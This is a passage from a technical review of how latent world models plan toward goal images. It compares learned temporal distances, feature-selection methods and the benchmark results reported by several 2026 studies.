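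Each evaluation used 96 episodes on the simulated tasks in the first five rows, 32 on Robocasa and 64 on DROID, and the figures average three training runs and many late checkpoints. The Robocasa differences are well within the noise, since the tuned model's 25.4% has a standard deviation of 16.6 points. The DROID row measures how closely the planned arm movements match the recorded ones, not the success rate, so a plan that reached the goal by another route would score lower.

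DINO-WM does much worse here than in its own paper, with 64% instead of 96% on Wall and 66% instead of 90% on Push-T. One likely reason is that Terver and colleagues run a single plan on these tasks, while Zhou and colleagues replan.

The table's V-JEPA 2-AC figures come from a version that Terver and colleagues retrained after fixing a bug in the code for one of its training losses. The public version scored much lower on DROID, but its predictions looked about as good as the fixed model's when decoded into images, so good-looking predictions are a poor guide to how well a model plans. Terver and colleagues still credit the original work with beating Octo, a model that maps images and instructions directly to robot actions, at manipulating objects with image subgoals.

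The image encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 clearly beat the video encoders V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 at the same size. Terver and colleagues think this is because DINO features separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches. DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only on the realistic images of DROID and Robocasa. On the maze and Wall tasks it trained more slowly and performed worse in the end, so no single latent space was best in all these results.

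A bigger encoder did not help in simulation either. On a Meta-World task, the distance to the goal varied about ten times less, in relative terms, with the large encoder than with the small one. Presumably the large encoder captures more detail about the scene, all of which affects the distance, but most of which stays the same as the arm moves. However, larger models planned better on DROID.

Euclidean (L2) distance generally worked better than L1, with a few exceptions among individual models, and the difference was large on some tasks. On Wall, switching the tuned model from L2 to L1 cut its success rate from 78.8% to 46.7%, with the same embeddings and the same search. One possible reason is that L2 gives more weight to the few patches that change a lot, such as those that show the dot, and less to small changes everywhere else. The claim that a plain distance is enough is therefore incomplete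 unless the distance is specified. The study compared only these two distances, not a learned distance or a classifier.

The choice of planner also made a large difference. With DINO-WM's embeddings and L2 distance, gradient descent succeeded 62% of the time on the Meta-World reaching task, compared with 45% for the cross-entropy method, but gradient descent almost never succeeded on Wall.

Two of their findings count against relying on the image alone. The first is that models did consistently better when they also received proprioception (the arm's own sensor readings) and a goal reading to go with the goal image. Without these readings, the Meta-World arm would get close to its target and then waver, because near the goal a small movement hardly changes the embedding. The tuned model for the simulated tasks uses proprioception, so its results don't show how well a goal image works by itself.

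The second concerns grasping. In a Meta-World pick-up task, the model predicted that the gripper was holding the object, but in the simulator the gripper moved to the target empty. The predicted final state matched the goal, so a better distance function would not have detected the error.

### Goal images from the same episode

All these results depend on where the goal images came from. For Push-T, DROID and Robocasa, Terver and colleagues take the start and goal images from the same recording, as Maes and colleagues do. For Meta-World, both images come from the same simulator setup. The lighting, camera, background and any bystanders are therefore the same or nearly the same in both images, regardless of the encoder.

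The exceptions are Wall and PointMaze, where Terver and colleagues draw the start and the goal at random, and the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, who sample random goals throughout. Random pairs test navigation harder, but they barely test the latent space harder, because the same simulator draws both images in the same style and a maze image shows almost nothing except the maze and the ball. Zhou and colleagues also tried layouts and objects that were absent from training. DINO-WM succeeded in 82% of trials when the wall and door were in new places, but in only 34% when it had to push blocks of new shapes. These trials test whether the predictor works in a new scene, not whether the planner works when the goal image differs from the scene.

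When the start and goal images come from the same episode, a high success rate cannot show that the encoder has dropped irrelevant detail, which is the property this view depends on. Suppose two encoders record a cube's position equally well, but one ignores the room's brightness and the other devotes half its coordinates to it. Because the brightness is the same in both images, it adds nothing to the cost under either encoder, and planning may work equally well with both. A high success rate shows only that the embedding contains enough relevant detail to rank plans when the irrelevant detail already matches.

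A goal photograph taken on another day could still work. By the constant-offset argument, a brighter room does no harm as long as the encoder keeps brightness separate from the cube's position and the predictor carries the brightness forward correctly. The evaluations do not test either condition. A person who walks past during the task is a harder case, because the robot may be able to hide the person from the camera by moving its arm. A shifted camera is worse still, because it changes where the cube appears in the picture. The goal embedding may then correspond to the wrong place on the table, and no constant offset can describe that error.

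Terver and colleagues did run into the camera problem, but with the predictor rather than the goal. They had to adjust the viewpoint in Robocasa to resemble DROID's because their models otherwise predicted the results of actions poorly. Even then, the model's predictions in the reaching task always placed the arm to the left of where it really went. A simple, direct test of the goal image would be to take it from another reset of the same environment, with the irrelevant things changed.

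Maes and colleagues chose their procedure to guarantee a reachable goal. That is a fair reason when comparing planners, but it is irrelevant to whether the encoder ignores what it should.

Another of their experiments comes closer to an answer. Partway through a recording, they changed an object's colour or suddenly moved it to a random position, then measured how far the next embedding was from LeWorldModel's prediction. Moving the object raised this error significantly in all three environments, while changing its colour raised it less, and not significantly. So LeWorldModel's embedding seems to depend more on where things are than on how they look, as the view requires. With DINO-WM, both changes raised the error in TwoRoom and Push-T, which suggests that its frozen features do encode colour. But an object's colour probably never varied in LeWorldModel's training recordings, in which case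 nothing in training required the encoder to represent it. The experiment did not test the harder case of a clock that runs in every recording.

Terver and colleagues leave room to change both the encoder and the cost function. They describe work that adapts frozen encoders as complementary to their own, including an added encoder based on bisimulation, which treats two states as the same if they behave alike in a given task. They also point out that a planner can use any non-negative function of the embedding as its cost, because the world model never learned a particular one. This option returns to the cost module of LeCun's 2022 paper, but a goal image is then no longer enough, since someone has to write the cost function or collect the data to learn it.

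## The view that the distance to the goal should be learned

A planner can keep the goal image but replace the plain distance with an estimate of how many steps remain before the agent reaches the goal. An ordinary JEPA is not trained to make the distance between two embeddings measure this. Several researchers therefore learn a temporal distance from recorded behaviour and use it as the planner's objective, or reshape the latent space until plain distance tracks it. This group is hardly a rival to the previous one, since LeCun coauthored three of the studies below.

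### Looking near without being near

Straight-line distance to the goal can mislead a planner when a wall is in the way. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, use a two-room task called DotWall, with a wall at x = 32 and a doorway at y = 30. Suppose the goal is at (36, 10), just to the right of the wall, and the ball is at (28, 10), just to the left. The straight-line distance is 8 units, but the shortest route goes through the doorway and is about 41 units long. When the ball reaches the doorway, it has covered half of that route, yet its straight-line distance to the goal has risen to about 20. A planner that minimizes this distance and looks only a few steps ahead keeps the ball where it is, because moving toward the doorway increases the distance.

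Distance between embeddings can fail in the same way as straight-line distance. Mylonas and Spyropoulos drew the ball at every permitted position and compared each picture's embedding with that of the goal image. Their encoder was I-JEPA, a JEPA pretrained on still images. For pairs of positions across the wall from the goal, the position with the shorter route had the smaller embedding distance only 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Embedding distance was often informative close to the goal.

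The planner needs $d^*(s, g)$, the smallest number of steps that lead from state $s$ to state $g$. This distance is zero when the two states are the same, and a detour through a third state can never make it shorter. It can differ between the two directions. For example, an agent can fall off a ledge in fewer steps than it needs to climb back. Such a function is a quasimetric. If no sequence of actions leads from $s$ to $g$, the distance is infinite.

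### Distance as a value function

The idea comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to reach any goal it is given rather than maximise one fixed reward. In *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) trained such a system on recordings of random behaviour. The reward was 1 when the next image exactly matched the goal and 0 otherwise, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. A goal $d$ steps away is then worth $\gamma^d$, so the number of steps can be calculated from the learned value. They used this number to score predicted video frames, and the success rate was at least 50% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier ways of scoring images.

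Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, build the same quantity into a JEPA's latent space. They define the value of state $s$ for goal $g$ as the negative distance between the embeddings, $V(s,g) = -\lVert \mathrm{enc}(s) - \mathrm{enc}(g) \rVert$, and train the encoder with the loss

$$L_\tau\big(-\mathbf{1}[s_t \neq g] + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1}, g) - V(s_t, g)\big), \qquad L_\tau(x) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}[x<0]|\,x^2$$

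The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s_t \neq g]$ adds a penalty of one for every step at which the state is not exactly the goal. The bar means that training treats the barred term as a fixed target. With distance defined as $D = -V$, the error is zero when $D(s_t,g) = 1 + \gamma D(s_{t+1},g)$, so a state one step further back is about one unit further from the goal.

With $\tau = 0.8$, the function $L_\tau$ weights an overestimate of the distance four times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. This biases $D$ towards the length of the shortest continuation in the recordings instead of the average length, which matters because the agent in the recordings moves at random and seldom takes the shortest route.

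Destrade and colleagues tested the method on 200 instances of a two-room task and 80 mazes:

| What trains the encoder | Two rooms, small moves | Two rooms, large moves | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss and a term against collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value loss, Euclidean distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value loss, quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value loss, quasimetric, and prediction loss | 61% | 85% | 43% |

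The quasimetric version clearly helped with small moves, but its lead in the maze could be due to chance, given 80 trials. Training the encoder for prediction as well as on the value loss made planning worse (last row), which is a problem for using one latent space for both purposes. The best version trains the encoder on the value loss alone and fits the predictor afterwards.

The method also gives weak guidance far from the goal. With $\gamma = 0.98$, which Destrade and colleagues use for the Euclidean version, a goal 100 steps away should have a distance of 43 and one 200 steps away a distance of 49. They also warn that the loss is biased in random environments. Because it favours short continuations, it can treat a lucky outcome as one the agent can choose.

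### Counting steps in the recordings

A recording that passes through frame $i$ and later through frame $j$ already supplies an estimate of the distance between them, namely $j - i$. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, use this number as a training label. They keep LeWorldModel's encoder, predictor and SIGReg term, and add a small network $d_\psi$ with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{i<j}\big[\rho\big(d_\psi(z_i, z_j) - (j-i)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ m - d_\psi(z_i, z_{g'})\big)\big]$$

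Here $\rho$ is a smoothed absolute error. The second term takes the goal frame $z_{g'}$ from a different recording and penalises the network for predicting a distance to it smaller than a margin $m$. Without this term, the training data would contain no pairs of states that are far apart because no recording connects them. Some of these pairs are in fact close, so the term sometimes penalises a correct prediction. The network can also give different distances in the two directions between a pair of states.

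The label $j - i$ is an upper bound on the true distance. If the agent wanders for 30 steps between two places that are two steps apart, the label is 30. The value loss partly corrects for such wandering, but this regression does not, so it depends on fairly direct demonstrations.

Bai and Xiong report 100% success on TwoRoom with the learned distance, against 97.4% for LeWorldModel. On Push-T, with the same trained model, planning succeeded in 69% of trials with the learned distance and 86% with the plain latent distance, even though the learned distance followed the number of remaining steps more closely (a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79). Nearly all the failures with the learned distance came after the disc had touched the block, when success depends on small differences in position and angle that a count of steps hardly reflects. Using the learned distance when the disc was far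 from the block and the plain one when it was near raised success to only 78%.

They therefore plan with the plain distance on Push-T and OGBench-Cube. The temporal loss still helps there by reshaping the embedding, and it raised success on OGBench-Cube from 68% to 82%. On Reacher, the learned distance beat LeWorldModel by 96% to 94% when the cost included the average over the predicted steps, but lost by 74% to 86% when only the last step counted. These are single runs, so the 2-point lead means little, though the 12-point deficit is harder to dismiss.

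### Ranking frames instead of counting steps

A planner only has to rank its candidates, so a learned distance can do without exact step counts. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, train a small network on LeWorldModel's frozen embeddings using three frames from one recording: an anchor, a frame $k$ steps later, and a frame another $\Delta$ steps after that. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ m + d_\theta(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d_\theta(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\big)$$

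The loss is zero when the last frame is further from the anchor than the middle frame by at least the margin $m$. Average success over four tasks rose from 33% to 63%, without rewards or a success signal. Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon on OGBench-Cube, which may account for part of the gain.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos use ranking too, but let the planner collect its own training data. They insert a small network, the adapter $A_\theta$, between the frozen I-JEPA embeddings and the cost:

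$$c_\theta(z, z_g) = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert A_\theta(z_i) - A_\theta(z_{g,i}) \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over $N = 256$ image patches with $D = 1{,}280$ numbers each. The adapter initially leaves its input unchanged, so the planner begins with the raw latent cost. Since that cost often works near a goal, training starts there and spreads outwards:

1. The researchers place the ball in a small square around a goal, and the planner tries to reach it.
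2. From each successful run, they take pairs of consecutive recorded frames and train the adapter to give the later frame a lower cost than the earlier one, by at least a margin.
3. They do this three times, each time planning with the updated adapter, then widen the square and start again.

The procedure cuts loops out of the runs before forming the pairs. Failed runs also contribute, because a frame that resembles frames on several successful routes ranks above one that does not. In DotWall, the procedure used 12 training goals, eight squares and 6,121 rollouts, of which 5,721 succeeded. It needs a signal for whether each run reached the goal, and a way to place the ball at chosen distances from the goal.

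Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested 50 cases per task, using ten goals that the adapter had not trained on. They ran each case with both costs, keeping the start, goal, world model, search settings and random seed the same.

| Cases | Raw latent cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 (54%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| DotWall, goal in the same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
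| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 (82%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| PointMaze, goal nearby | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

Because only the cost changed, this is good evidence that the cost was at fault in these two tasks. Most of the gain also came in cases that need a detour, as the argument about the wall predicts. In DotWall, the adapter solved every case that the raw cost had solved, plus 22 more.

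The adapter also worked to some extent when the wall and the doorway moved. It correctly ranked 77.1% of pairs across the wall from the goal, compared with 48.5% for the raw cost, but Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not run the planner in this test. Both tasks have only two position coordinates. The researchers expect the number of starting positions needed for training to grow rapidly as coordinates are added, so a robot arm with several joints would need many more.

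### Straightening the path

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, keep the Euclidean distance and bend the latent space to suit it. If $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ is the step from one embedding to the next, they add to the prediction loss a penalty on turning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}$$

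If every step along a route points the same way and has length $c$, two states $n$ steps apart are $nc$ apart, so plain distance is proportional to the number of steps. The penalty controls only the direction of the steps, so their equal length is an extra assumption. In the mazes that Wang and colleagues mapped, distance after straightening closely followed the true number of steps, even though the recordings contained many inefficient routes.

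The tests used frozen DINOv2 features with a small trainable layer on top. With gradient planning and no replanning, success rose from 44% to 94% on a U-shaped maze and from 70% to 77% on Push-T. Success with the cross-entropy method usually rose too, but it fell from 93% to 87% on a larger maze. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports that the same penalty also helps LeWorldModel, most clearly on OGBench-Cube and TwoRoom.

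Wang and colleagues also built a maze in which touching the right edge moves the agent to the left side, so two positions that look far apart can be one step from each other. Straightening brought the latent distances much closer to the true step counts, and in the run they show, the agent used the shortcut to reach its target. So the method can learn from dynamics as well as appearance. However, the shortcut works in only one direction, which a symmetric distance cannot express. Wang and colleagues suggest a quasimetric for such cases.

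### A countdown that has already passed

A learned distance can account for walls, but the Mario project had trouble with a timer. Suppose the two-room scene contains a countdown clock that shows 120 in the goal image and 100 now. The ball can still reach the right place, but no sequence of actions can reproduce the goal image exactly, so $d^*$ is infinite from every position. A planner with a perfect temporal distance would therefore give every plan the same score and would not favor plans that head for the doorway.

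The plain distance can do better here. By the constant-offset argument, it can still rank the plans correctly if the encoder keeps the clock separate from the ball and the predictor gets the clock right.

A similar problem arises when the goal image shows a clock reading that has not yet occurred. Suppose the goal image shows 60, the clock reads 100 and drops by one at each step, and the ball can wait at the goal. The exact scene is then 40 steps away from every position from which the ball can reach the goal in time, and infinitely far from all the others. Among the feasible positions, the distance depends only on the clock, so it cannot show which are closer to the goal.

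With discounting, the distance to an unreachable goal is finite but still the same from every state. In the loss of Destrade and colleagues, such a goal adds one unit at every step forever, which comes to a discounted total of 50 when $\gamma = 0.98$.

A learned estimate is useful in this situation only if it is inexact in a way that treats scenes with different clock readings as nearly the same but still distinguishes positions of the ball. The training losses do little to encourage this, and some encourage the opposite. In Bai and Xiong's regression, the label $j - i$ is exactly the difference between the two clock readings. In Yu and Ye's ranking loss, that difference puts every set of three frames in the right order. A network could minimize either loss using only the clock reading. During planning, it would then assign the same cost to all candidates of the same length.

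Straightening has a related weakness, because giving the clock more weight in the embedding lowers the penalty. Suppose the ball moves one unit in latent space and then turns back, so that the cosine between the two steps is −1. If the clock also moves the embedding three units in a perpendicular direction at each step, the cosine becomes (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of shortcut in a related method, which trains a network to tell whether one video frame really follows another. The network can minimise its loss by tracking only background changes that persist over time but do not depend on the agent. In experiments on a grid world and a shooting game, the method was especially prone to fail when such changes were present, while a method that also learned from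 the agent's actions continued to work well.

Bai and Xiong's second term offers some protection, because it replaces the goal frame with one from another recording at the same time index. If all the countdowns started together, both frames show the same reading, so a network that used only the clock would give them the same distance. When the gap is short, this distance is below the margin and the loss penalises it. The network must then use another difference between the recordings, which could be the ball but could also be the background. Tian and colleagues similarly expected a learned distance to depend too much on the robot's arm, so for their negative examples they chose goals from other recordings in which the arm was in nearly the same position and the objects probably were not.

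Other nuisance states should cause less trouble. An animation that repeats every few frames is little help in telling how much time separates two distant frames, and the same is true of an enemy that wanders about. A distance trained on time should therefore give both little weight. Of the three mismatches in the Mario project, a learned temporal distance would probably help more with the animation and the enemies than with the timer.

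The closest test is FourRoomDistractors, one of Yu and Ye's four tasks. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a task in which an agent moves through four rooms while a second dot moves independently and sometimes jumps to a random place. The learned distance raised success from 41% to 79%, or to 81% when the planner averaged the distance over the whole rollout. The method can therefore work with a distractor present, but the result does not show that it removes the distractor's effect, because the task also has walls and Yu and Ye did not run it without the second dot. The random jumps also make the dot's position a poor measure of elapsed time, so the result is weak evidence about a countdown.

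None of the other studies tests a scene with a clock in it. Tian and colleagues had a simulated arm move objects among distractors, which clutter the scene but don't count down as a clock does. Destrade, Wang, Bai, Mylonas and their coauthors used standard navigation and manipulation tasks and added nothing irrelevant to the scene.

The adapter might cope better than the others because it learns from a success signal. In DotWall, a run succeeds when the ball reaches the goal position. If a clock were visible and the goal images showed various readings, some successful runs would end with the clock further from the goal image's reading than when they began. The clock would then not reliably predict the correct ranking, so training could teach the adapter to ignore it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not try this, but it would be a simple experiment.

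The success signal helps because it counts the right position as success whatever the clock reads. The corresponding change to the value loss replaces $\mathbf{1}[s_t \neq g]$ with $\mathbf{1}[s_t \notin G]$, where the goal set $G$ contains all the states that count as success. The distance to the nearest member of $G$ stays finite even after the clock has passed its reading in the goal image, and it again measures how far the ball has to go. However, a single goal image does not specify which states belong to $G$.

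## The view that only task-relevant features should count

A goal image fixes every visible detail of the scene, including many that have nothing to do with the task. One way to turn it into a goal set is to decide which features matter and accept every state that agrees with the goal image in those features. If $\phi(z)$ stands for the task-relevant features recorded in embedding $z$, the cost becomes

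$$C_\phi(\hat z_H) = \lVert \phi(\hat z_H) - \phi(z_g) \rVert^2$$

For Mario, $\phi$ could be his position. Differences in the timer, the enemies in view or his animation frame would then add nothing to the cost. The person still supplies a goal image, and the planner searches as before.

Obtaining $\phi$ is the hard part. Researchers have built the selection of relevant features into the cost, the encoder, an extra loss used only during training, and the quantity the model learns to predict. The choice matters because some of these methods remove nuisance features from the comparison, while others leave them in and only strengthen the relevant ones.

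### Selecting in the cost

The most direct method is to train a linear probe $W$ to read the relevant quantity from the embedding, and then to compare readings instead of embeddings:

$$C_W(\hat z_H) = \lVert W\hat z_H - Wz_g \rVert^2$$

Fitting the probe requires some frames labelled with the true quantity. The cost then ignores any change in the embedding that leaves the probe's output the same, so it can work even when the encoder mixes features. In the earlier example of mixing, where the planner stopped two units before the flag, let the directions for position and timer be (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). The output of a probe with weights (1, −0.58) changes by one for each unit of position and does not change with the timer. The cost is now 0 at the flag and 4 two units short of it, whatever the timer shows.

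For training to find a probe that reads Mario's position and ignores the timer, the two must vary separately in the labelled frames. If Mario runs right at the same speed in every recording, the timer predicts his position perfectly, and the probe may read the timer instead.

The probe also has to be accurate enough for the task. The one in the Mario project read horizontal position well but not vertical position. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) measured probe error on a simulated cube-stacking task in which the robot's hand must end within 2 cm of its position in the goal state. A linear probe on LeWorldModel's embeddings located the hand with a median error of 3.2 cm. On frozen encoders, the median error was 3.1 cm for a small DINOv2, 2.1 cm for a larger one and 4.0 cm for V-JEPA 2. A planner that compares two readings may do somewhat better, because the probe's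 errors on two similar frames may be in the same direction and cancel out.

A mask selects pixels instead of directions in the embedding. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give a robot a black-and-white image that marks the target object in the current camera frame. A pretrained object detector can draw the mask, and so can a simple colour filter. The robot needs no picture of the finished task. Its reward can depend only on the fraction $f$ of the frame that the mask covers:

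$$R = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10f}} - 1$$

The camera moves with the robot, so the object fills more of the frame as the robot gets closer. An object that fills 5% of the frame gives a reward of 0.24, and one that fills 10% gives 0.46. Shahriar and colleagues report a 99% success rate in reaching objects with two kinds of robot arm, including objects not seen in training.

A timer elsewhere in the frame has no effect on this reward unless the detector mistakes it for the target. However, the method trains a policy, a network that chooses actions directly, rather than planning with a world model. A latent planner predicts embeddings, not images, so it would need another network to predict the mask from each embedding. With a fixed camera, the size of the mask would also be a poor measure of progress. The planner would have to compare the object's position with its goal position, much as Ebert and colleagues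 did with marked points.

### Merging states that behave alike

A probe or a mask leaves the nuisance in the embedding and ignores it when scoring. The encoder could instead leave it out, which would also spare the predictor the work of predicting it. Bisimulation is a way to decide what to leave out without listing features. It treats two states as the same if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. A graded version defines a distance between states:

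$$d(s,s') = |r(s) - r(s')| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s),\, P(\cdot \mid s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the expected reward, $P(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution of next states, $W_1$ measures how far apart two such distributions are, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1.

This definition handles the timer well. Suppose Mario stands in the same place in two scenes with different timer readings, and the reward depends only on reaching the flag. If time never runs out, the two scenes lead to the same rewards forever, so their distance is zero and the encoder should merge them. If Mario dies when the timer reaches zero, the distance is positive.

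But it needs a reward. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, drop the reward term so that training remains reward-free. They add a small network to frozen DINOv2 features that shrinks each of 196 patch vectors from 384 numbers to 32, and they train it together with a predictor $T$. Besides the prediction error, the loss includes

$$\big(\lVert w - w' \rVert - \gamma \lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a') \rVert\big)^2$$

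where $w$ and $w'$ are the reduced embeddings of two states from different recordings, and $a$ and $a'$ are the actions taken there. Two states should be close together if their predicted successors are.

Toso and colleagues argue that similar transitions are enough to define which states are equivalent. But the reward was the only term that forced any states apart. Without it, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the definition, and an encoder that gives every frame the same embedding has zero loss. Toso and colleagues prevent this collapse with terms that spread the embeddings out, but those terms don't require the embeddings to spread by ball position rather than by timer reading.

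If anything, the loss is lower for the timer than for the ball. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and two states 10 units apart, a gap between timer readings is still 10 at the next step, so the loss is $(10 - 9)^2 = 1$. If the gap is between ball positions, the agent's actions might change it to 8 or 12, and the average loss over these two outcomes is 4.24.

Toso and colleagues use a separate method to reduce the influence of backgrounds. They noticed that the direction in which DINOv2's embeddings vary most in the maze mainly encodes background and layout. After a warm-up period, they therefore stop requiring the reduced embeddings to spread along their own leading direction, so the encoder can let variation along it shrink. Here the designers choose what is irrelevant, and the method relies on the background being what varies most.

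They trained on the normal background and altered the scene only in the tests, with 50 pairs of start and goal for each condition. For Push-T they trained both models on just 1,000 samples. The success rates below follow from the relative losses that they report:

| Test scene | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 78% | 48% | 36% |
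| Slight colour change | 72% | 80% | 38% | 36% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 76% | 38% | 36% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 86% | 14% | 32% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 78% | 24% | 32% |
| Moving coloured dots | 78% | 82% | 12% | 30% |

The method helps with changed backgrounds. A simpler remedy, training DINO-WM with random backgrounds in 40% of the data, did as well on the two milder changes in the maze, but its success rate fell to 64% on the large gradient. The pretrained features seem to contribute a lot to the result. When Toso and colleagues trained the visual encoder from scratch, success in the maze fell from 68% on the normal background to 26% after the large colour change.

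The moving dots most resemble a timer, since they change by themselves and never affect the agent. In the maze, they reduce DINO-WM's successes by only one trial in fifty, so a better encoder could recover little. The Push-T result is more encouraging, although JEPA-Bisim starts from a lower success rate there. The dots were absent from training in both tasks. A timer that runs in every training recording is a harder case, because the encoder could have learned to represent it.

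### Telling the encoder what to keep

Which features are nuisances depends on the task. A red block can be the target under one instruction and clutter under another, and an encoder that gives each image a single embedding cannot keep the block only when it matters. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore give the encoder a short text query, such as "red ball", along with the image. Their system, ConfigWM, takes up the configurator idea from LeCun's 2022 paper.

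The encoder learns from pairs of images, one noisy and one clean. The researchers make these from ordinary recordings of TwoRoom, Push-T and OGBench-Cube. A segmentation model cuts moving objects out of other recordings, and a program recolours them and pastes them in, frame by frame, so that each follows a realistic path. The additions are extra balls in TwoRoom and extra T-shaped blocks in Push-T. In OGBench-Cube, they are entire scenes with another robot arm, tiled next to the original. There are nine levels, from d0 with no distractors to d8 with eight. The task, actions, goal and path of the real target are the same at every level.

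The encoder is trained to predict the DINOv2 features of the clean image from the noisy image and the query. The clean image contains only the object the query names and the parts of the scene needed for the task. The loss is lower when a prediction is closer to its own clean image than to others. Some of those others come from the same noisy image with a different query, so the encoder cannot succeed by ignoring the query. The dataset has about 57 million combinations of noisy image, query and clean image.

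After this training, Shen and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a projection to 192 numbers and a LeWorldModel-style predictor on top of it. The planner encodes the current frame and the goal image with the same query, then uses the ordinary squared distance.

With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept on average 83.8% of the success rate it had without any, while the other models kept 42.0%. In this comparison every model trained and planned at the same distractor level, so the other models had seen distractors in training too. The underlying success rates give a more mixed picture:

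| Task | Random actions | LeWorldModel, d0 → d8 | Plain DINOv2, d0 → d8 | ConfigWM, d0 → d8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | about 30% | 100% → 41% | 98% → 53% | 97% → 94% |
| Push-T | 4% | 81% → 6% | 59% → 4% | 49% → 36% |
| OGBench-Cube | 53% | 81% → 53% | 81% → 53% | 83% → 68% |

ConfigWM clearly succeeds on TwoRoom. On OGBench-Cube, random actions succeed 53% of the time, so even a model that has stopped working would keep about 65% of the score it gets without distractors. ConfigWM's advantage over random actions there fell from 30 points to 15 when distractors were added. On Push-T without distractors, it did much worse than LeWorldModel, so anyone who expects no distractors would do better without the filter.

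ConfigWM's query also specifies which of nine similar objects is the target, while the other models have to infer this from which object responds to the actions. The planner relies heavily on this information. When Shen and colleagues changed only the query, so that it named another object in the scene, average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of random actions.

ConfigWM's encoder learns to discard whatever appears in the noisy training images but not in the clean ones, so it would probably ignore Mario's enemies if the clean images left them out. It might not ignore the timer, because if both images in a pair show the same reading, the encoder will learn to keep it. Preventing this would require pairs in which the clean image omits the timer or always shows the same number. Mario's animation is harder to exclude because his pose is part of the object that the query names,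 so deleting other objects won't remove it.

Shen and colleagues also made pairs from real videos without manual labelling. They used a vision-language model to generate a list of irrelevant objects from the task description, and an image editor to add those objects to the frame. With four large pretrained encoders, training on these pairs made the added objects harder to detect in the features and left the task-relevant regions about as easy to detect as before. They did not test planning on this data, and the method relies on the vision-language model to identify what is irrelevant.

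### Strengthening the relevant features in training

Hara and Suzuki leave the planner and its cost alone and change only what the world model learns. They call the quantities in a task's success test the success-criterion quantities. For cube stacking these are the positions of the hand and the cubes. Their loss asks a linear layer $W_k$ to read each such quantity $p^{(k)}$ from the embedding. Leaving out the averaging over frames, it is

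$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{wm}} + \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{d_k}\Big(\lVert W_k z_t - p_t^{(k)} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_k \hat z_t - p_t^{(k)} \rVert^2\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{wm}}$ is the world model's usual loss, $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in the quantity and $\lambda_k$ is a weight. The same layer has to work on the encoder's output $z_t$ and on the predictor's output $\hat z_t$, because the planner will compare one with the other. After training, Hara and Suzuki throw the layer away. The recorded positions are therefore necessary for training but not for planning.

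Supervising the hand alone cut the error in reading its position from about 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm. To test whether planning improved, they ran the models with and without the extra loss on the same 2,000 pairs of start and goal, drawn from the recordings with the goal 25 steps after the start. Their statistical test uses only the trials where one model succeeded and the other failed, so differences in difficulty between trials cancel out. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, with asterisks marking significant changes. The last row uses 1,000 pairs.

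| Task and model | Without the loss | Hand only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes, LeWorldModel | 30.1% | −1.3 | −0.4 | +5.1* |
| Coffee machine, LeWorldModel | 34.0% | 0.0 | +3.9* | −0.6 |
| OGBench-Cube, LeWorldModel | 68.5% | +0.3 | +3.4* | +3.3* |
| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 91.5% | +2.0* | +0.2 | +3.5* |
| Stacking cubes, DINOv2 | 32.0% | +7.1* | −7.7* | +4.2* |

In the coffee task, the robot must put a pod into a machine. In Push-T, the "hand" is the disc that pushes the block. Success in OGBench-Cube depends only on the block, and supervising the hand there made no significant difference. Hara and Suzuki also tried a two-joint arm task, where neither version of the loss helped.

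On each task, at least one version gains 3 to 5 points, but these gains are less certain than the asterisks indicate. The test accounts for chance in the choice of trials but not in training, and most versions were trained only once. For cube stacking, Hara and Suzuki trained the version with both quantities three times, using a smaller weight on the hand, and it gained 11.4, 3.7 and 1.4 points. All three runs improved, but the spread between them is larger than the typical gain in the table.

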